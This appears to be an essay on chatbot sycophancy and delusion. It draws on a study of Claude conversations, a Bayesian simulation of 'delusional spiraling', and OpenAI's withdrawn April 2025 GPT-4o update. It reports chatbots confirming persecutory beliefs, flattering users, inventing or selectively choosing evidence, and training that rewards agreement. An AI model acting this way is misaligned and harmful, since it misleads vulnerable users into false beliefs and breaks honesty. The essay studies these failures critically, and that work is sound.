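The opposite position is that chatbots are right about what such users want, since people seek agreement, rate it highly and come back for more. The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, and counted it as severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

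Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. This is close to OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, but OpenAI counted people based on what they wrote, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations based largely on what Claude wrote.

In one group of severe cases, Claude told people who believed they were being persecuted that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". The users had asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and treated each answer as proof. Across the moderate and severe cases, flattering agreement was the most common way Claude could distort a belief, and outright invention was rare. Users mostly sought validation and built on it, and rarely tested the belief.

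In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief.

The ratings show that many users were pleased, but not why. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked Claude's warmth or patience more than its agreement. Nobody showed the same users an honest reply for comparison, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

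Users may have been pleased partly because they did not know they had been misled. In the same data, ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These people could see the results, whereas someone who has adopted a false belief may not have seen anything go wrong yet. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers often identified the first group by whether they expressed regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly.

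More generally, Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, so it is hard to infer what people want from their behaviour. A man who returns every night to a chatbot that agrees with him may want agreement, or he may be lonely, or he may want the truth and think he is getting it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with people's values, partly because those preferences may rest on false information.

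### A careful user can still be misled

A mathematical model shows how a user who wants only the truth could become deluded, as the flattered users did. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate an ideal Bayesian, a user who never reasons wishfully and changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence, as she understands it, justifies.

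Suppose she wonders whether her formula breaks bank encryption. It doesn't, but she starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the formula works, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the wrong one.
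3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

The odds formula used earlier for signs of illness works here too. A report in favour of the formula is 60/40, or 1.5, times as likely if the formula works as if it doesn't, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5. A report against it divides them by 1.5. What matters is the number of supporting reports minus the number of opposing ones:

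| Supporting reports minus opposing reports | Her belief that the formula works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Each of these steps is reasonable, given what she believes about the chatbot. Her only mistake is to treat each reply as new evidence about encryption, when a sycophantic reply mostly reflects what she has just said. As she grows more confident in her belief, she states it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often.

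Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was already significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations, because the replies no longer depended on the truth. With these settings and fully sycophantic replies, whichever opinion the user states first has about a 74% chance of becoming the one they are sure of.

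A chatbot that made random false claims misled some users, but a sycophantic one misled more because its replies agreed with the user's opinion and so reinforced it.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to report. Although the formula doesn't work, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of suggesting that it does, so the chance that at least one of two pieces does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the user says the formula works, an impartial chatbot therefore supports her 40% of the time, and a sycophantic one 64% of the time, even though everything it reports is true.

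Warning the user also helped. The warned user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still reached false certainty more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could easily detect the sycophancy and discounted it. With both the warning and the ban on inventions, false certainty still became more common as sycophancy rose. Selected truths misled the warned user more than inventions did, probably because they are harder to spot.

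Chandra and colleagues' simulation gives a reason to doubt that users who return to a chatbot that agrees with them want agreement. The simulated user wants only the truth, but she would have good reason to rate the chatbot well, because each reply seems to teach her something. The simulation did not include ratings, so the point about ratings goes beyond its results.

Starting at 50% makes the spiral much easier. If she started by giving the formula a one-in-a-million chance of working, she would need 46 more supporting reports than opposing ones to reach 99%, and at first she would hardly ever suggest that it worked. Most people would start that low or lower on the idea that newscasters can read minds, so something else, such as a frightening experience, would first have to make it seem more likely.

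The simulated user can also still be corrected, since twelve opposing reports would bring her confidence from 99.2% back to 50%. By the usual definition, her belief is badly supported but not a delusion. The model therefore fits Brooks, who was persuaded by counterarguments, better than it fits someone whom no evidence can persuade.

Some users do seem to want agreement for its own sake. Chandra and colleagues cite studies of people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them. Some trusted it less, but others didn't mind, and one described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

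### What OpenAI rewarded in April 2025

A third view is that the model can describe both wishes correctly when asked, but its training rewards it for serving the immediate one. The clearest evidence about this reward comes from an update that OpenAI released and withdrew within days.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several measures and adjusting the models towards replies that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

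Before release, automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody was specifically measuring sycophancy. OpenAI released the update largely because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began to restore the earlier version on 28 April.

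The episode supports the third view, because OpenAI changed how it scored GPT-4o's replies, and nothing suggests that the update made the model worse at understanding what people meant. But the evidence is limited, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also cannot explain Brooks's conversations about pi, which began in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version.

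OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with a drafted message that the user regrets the next morning, but much less with a delusion, because someone who still believes it after six months may still be satisfied.

Training on people's preferences doesn't always reward agreement so strongly. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies from Claude that could distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were harmful about as often as randomly selected ones would have been.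 Since this model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies, a developer who wants fewer of them has to reward something else as well.

### Do the models know better?

*AI-Induced Psychosis* (August 2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the third view further. It points out that chatbots would readily agree that nobody should encourage psychosis, and could describe how to avoid doing so, yet told users in the middle of a delusion that they were brilliant. It concludes that a model that knows what is right does not reliably do it.

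The supplement compares the chatbot to a man called John, who says that flattering people close to psychosis is harmful, then tells his own vulnerable friends that they are geniuses. It argues that nobody should give someone like John power, even if most of his conversations do no harm and even if his friends might have fallen ill anyway.

The comparison leaves out the possibility that John has not noticed his friends are vulnerable, in which case he would be mistaken about them rather than ignoring what he knows. A chatbot can likewise state the general rule but fail to recognise that it applies to the current conversation. A Qwen model did this when it classed real users' delusions as role-play.

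The supplement also predicts that companies will eventually suppress most of this behaviour, and newer OpenAI models do endorse delusions far less often. It argues that such patches would not fix the underlying problem, which is that training produces motives nobody chose. A drop in bad replies can't show whether training does produce such motives.

In a more direct test, researchers would give the model the same conversation twice. The first time, the model would write the next reply. The second time, researchers would ask it whether the belief is well supported, what the user wants now, and what he would want on calm reflection. They would also ask the user what he wanted. The table shows how to interpret the results when the model's reply affirms the belief.

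| The model's separate view of the belief | Its separate view of the user's wishes | What the user says he wanted | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Any | Any | It misjudged the belief |
| Unsupported | Reassurance | The truth | It misread the user |
| Unsupported | Reassurance | Reassurance | It read him accurately |
| Unsupported | Reassurance now, the truth on reflection | The same | It read both wishes and served the first |

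The failure in the first row occurs before the question of what the user wants arises. Small models seem to fail this way often. Having them assess the belief before replying made their replies safer, which suggests that they could sometimes make a judgement they were not using.

A model may answer the separate question correctly because it had the information all along, or because the researchers drew its attention to the belief. Either could explain why Gemini judged Brooks's theory accurately in a new chat but went along with it mid-conversation.

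A firmer answer would come from training two copies of one model that differed only in whether users' ratings counted towards the score. If both copies labelled beliefs and wishes equally well when asked, but only the copy trained on ratings affirmed delusions in conversation, the ratings would be the cause. OpenAI came close to running this experiment by accident in April 2025, but it has not reported whether the two versions of GPT-4o differed in how well they recognised a delusion.

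### When reflection endorses the delusion

If training serves users' immediate wishes too well, the obvious remedy is to serve what they would want on reflection. This works for someone who sends an angry message at night and regrets it the next morning. It is much less clear that this works for delusions, because a person can reflect on a delusion for months and endorse it every time. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, most of the people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

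Reflective interests are supposed to be what someone would want on informed and calm consideration, so a defender of the test could say that the man with the newscasters isn't informed. But if the fact he is missing is that newscasters can't read thoughts, anyone applying the test must assume he is wrong before working out what he would want. That assumption is tolerable in his case, where general knowledge is enough to justify it, but not for a woman who says God spoke to her, because no known fact would settle whether He did.

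There are three ways to repair the idea. Each asks a different version of the user.

One way to find out what a user wants is to ask them after they recover. Judging by what Shah and Morrin's patient wrote afterwards, he would not have wanted the chatbot's encouragement. But a chatbot has to respond before the person recovers. Clinicians may also count giving up the belief as part of recovery, in which case we would expect a recovered person to reject the encouragement. And people tend to approve of whatever changed their minds, so the patient might also have approved of a chatbot that talked him into a new religion.

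Not everyone would favour caution in hindsight, either. Simon, the lawyer with the candle wax, would presumably have resented a chatbot that talked him out of his revelations. Later judgements are more useful to a developer than to a chatbot in the middle of a conversation. A developer could show the same replies to many people who have been through such episodes, including some who kept their beliefs, and ask which they wish they had received.

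The second repair uses instructions that the person gave in advance. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The woman who takes lithium could leave a similar instruction while she is well, such as "If I tell you I'm stopping my tablets, don't congratulate me. Ask how I've slept and tell me to ring my sister." ChatGPT already lets users give standing instructions, so this would need little new technology. It also mostly avoids the charge of paternalism, because the chatbot is doing what she decided.

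However, hardly anyone will write such an instruction before a first episode, which is when most of the Vanderbilt cases occurred. A harder objection is that she may cancel it. On Tuesday night she could write, "I said that before God healed me. Ignore it." It isn't obvious why her wishes in March should overrule her wishes in October, especially as people do sincerely change their religious views. A delay could be a fair compromise. If she had agreed that any cancellation would take three days, the wait would do little harm if she had really changed her mind, while a manic change of mind might pass or someone might notice it, though she could still open a different chatbot.

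The wording of a user's advance instructions also matters. A chatbot can recognise the condition in "If I say I'm stopping my tablets", but to act on "If I become delusional" it would have to tell a delusion from an unusual belief.

The third repair is to ask what a rational and informed version of the user would want, which is Gabriel's fourth level. This can be done for any user at any time, but nobody can check the answer. A chatbot that guesses what the informed user would want may attribute its developer's opinions to the user. Gabriel adds, following David Hume, that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including a self-destructive one.

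This repair works better if the added information is about the chatbot rather than the disputed belief. The man may be sure about the newscasters, but he probably doesn't know that a sycophantic model would have agreed with almost anyone, or that it can't observe his thoughts or the newscasters'. Someone who thinks he has found the truth has good reason to want to know which of his evidence is worthless. The chatbot can tell him this without deciding whether God spoke or whether he is ill. If he answers that he doesn't care, then he does want agreement for its own sake. The chatbot can still decline to say something it has no grounds for, because it doesn't need his permission to be honest.

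### Three requests

Each of the three positions fits some requests better than others. "Check my proof" is the easiest case, because the user's literal instruction, his intention and his reflective interests all call for finding any errors. Praise for a broken proof serves none of these, though he may enjoy it. If a chatbot finds an error, it should show him the line, even if he will be miserable about it. This is no more paternalistic than a mechanic reporting a fault in a car brought in for inspection.

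With "tell me I'm right", the accurate-reading view is at its strongest, because the user has said what he wants. Much depends on what he wants it for. Before a job interview, a nervous person who writes this wants encouragement, and the chatbot can give plenty of it without saying anything false. The man with the newscasters is asking for a statement of fact. A reply could be:

> "I can't tell you that, because I don't think newscasters can hear thoughts. If I said it only because you asked, you wouldn't learn anything about them. It sounds like you'd like someone on your side, though, and I'm happy to keep talking. What has tonight been like?"

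In this reply, the chatbot doesn't say what he asked it to say, but it responds to a wish that may have prompted his request. The chatbot is guessing about that wish, so it should accept correction about it if he says that he isn't lonely and is simply right.

Most people who ask a chatbot to "write a story in which I am the prophet" want a story, and the chatbot should write one without a lecture. A few might read it as a revelation. With them, the chatbot risks the opposite of the mistake in the proof example, because it can take the word "story" at face value when the user does not. If the user wrote earlier that God had appointed him and that he hasn't slept since Sunday, a flattering story would have much the same effect as telling him he is right.

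When the signs are mixed, the chatbot could ask a question any writer might be asked, such as "Should the prophet turn out to be mistaken?" A novelist may like the idea or reject it for the sake of the plot. A user who answers that the prophet cannot be mistaken, because this is really happening, is not asking for fiction. The chatbot should then decline to write the story, explain why, and ask how long the user has been awake.
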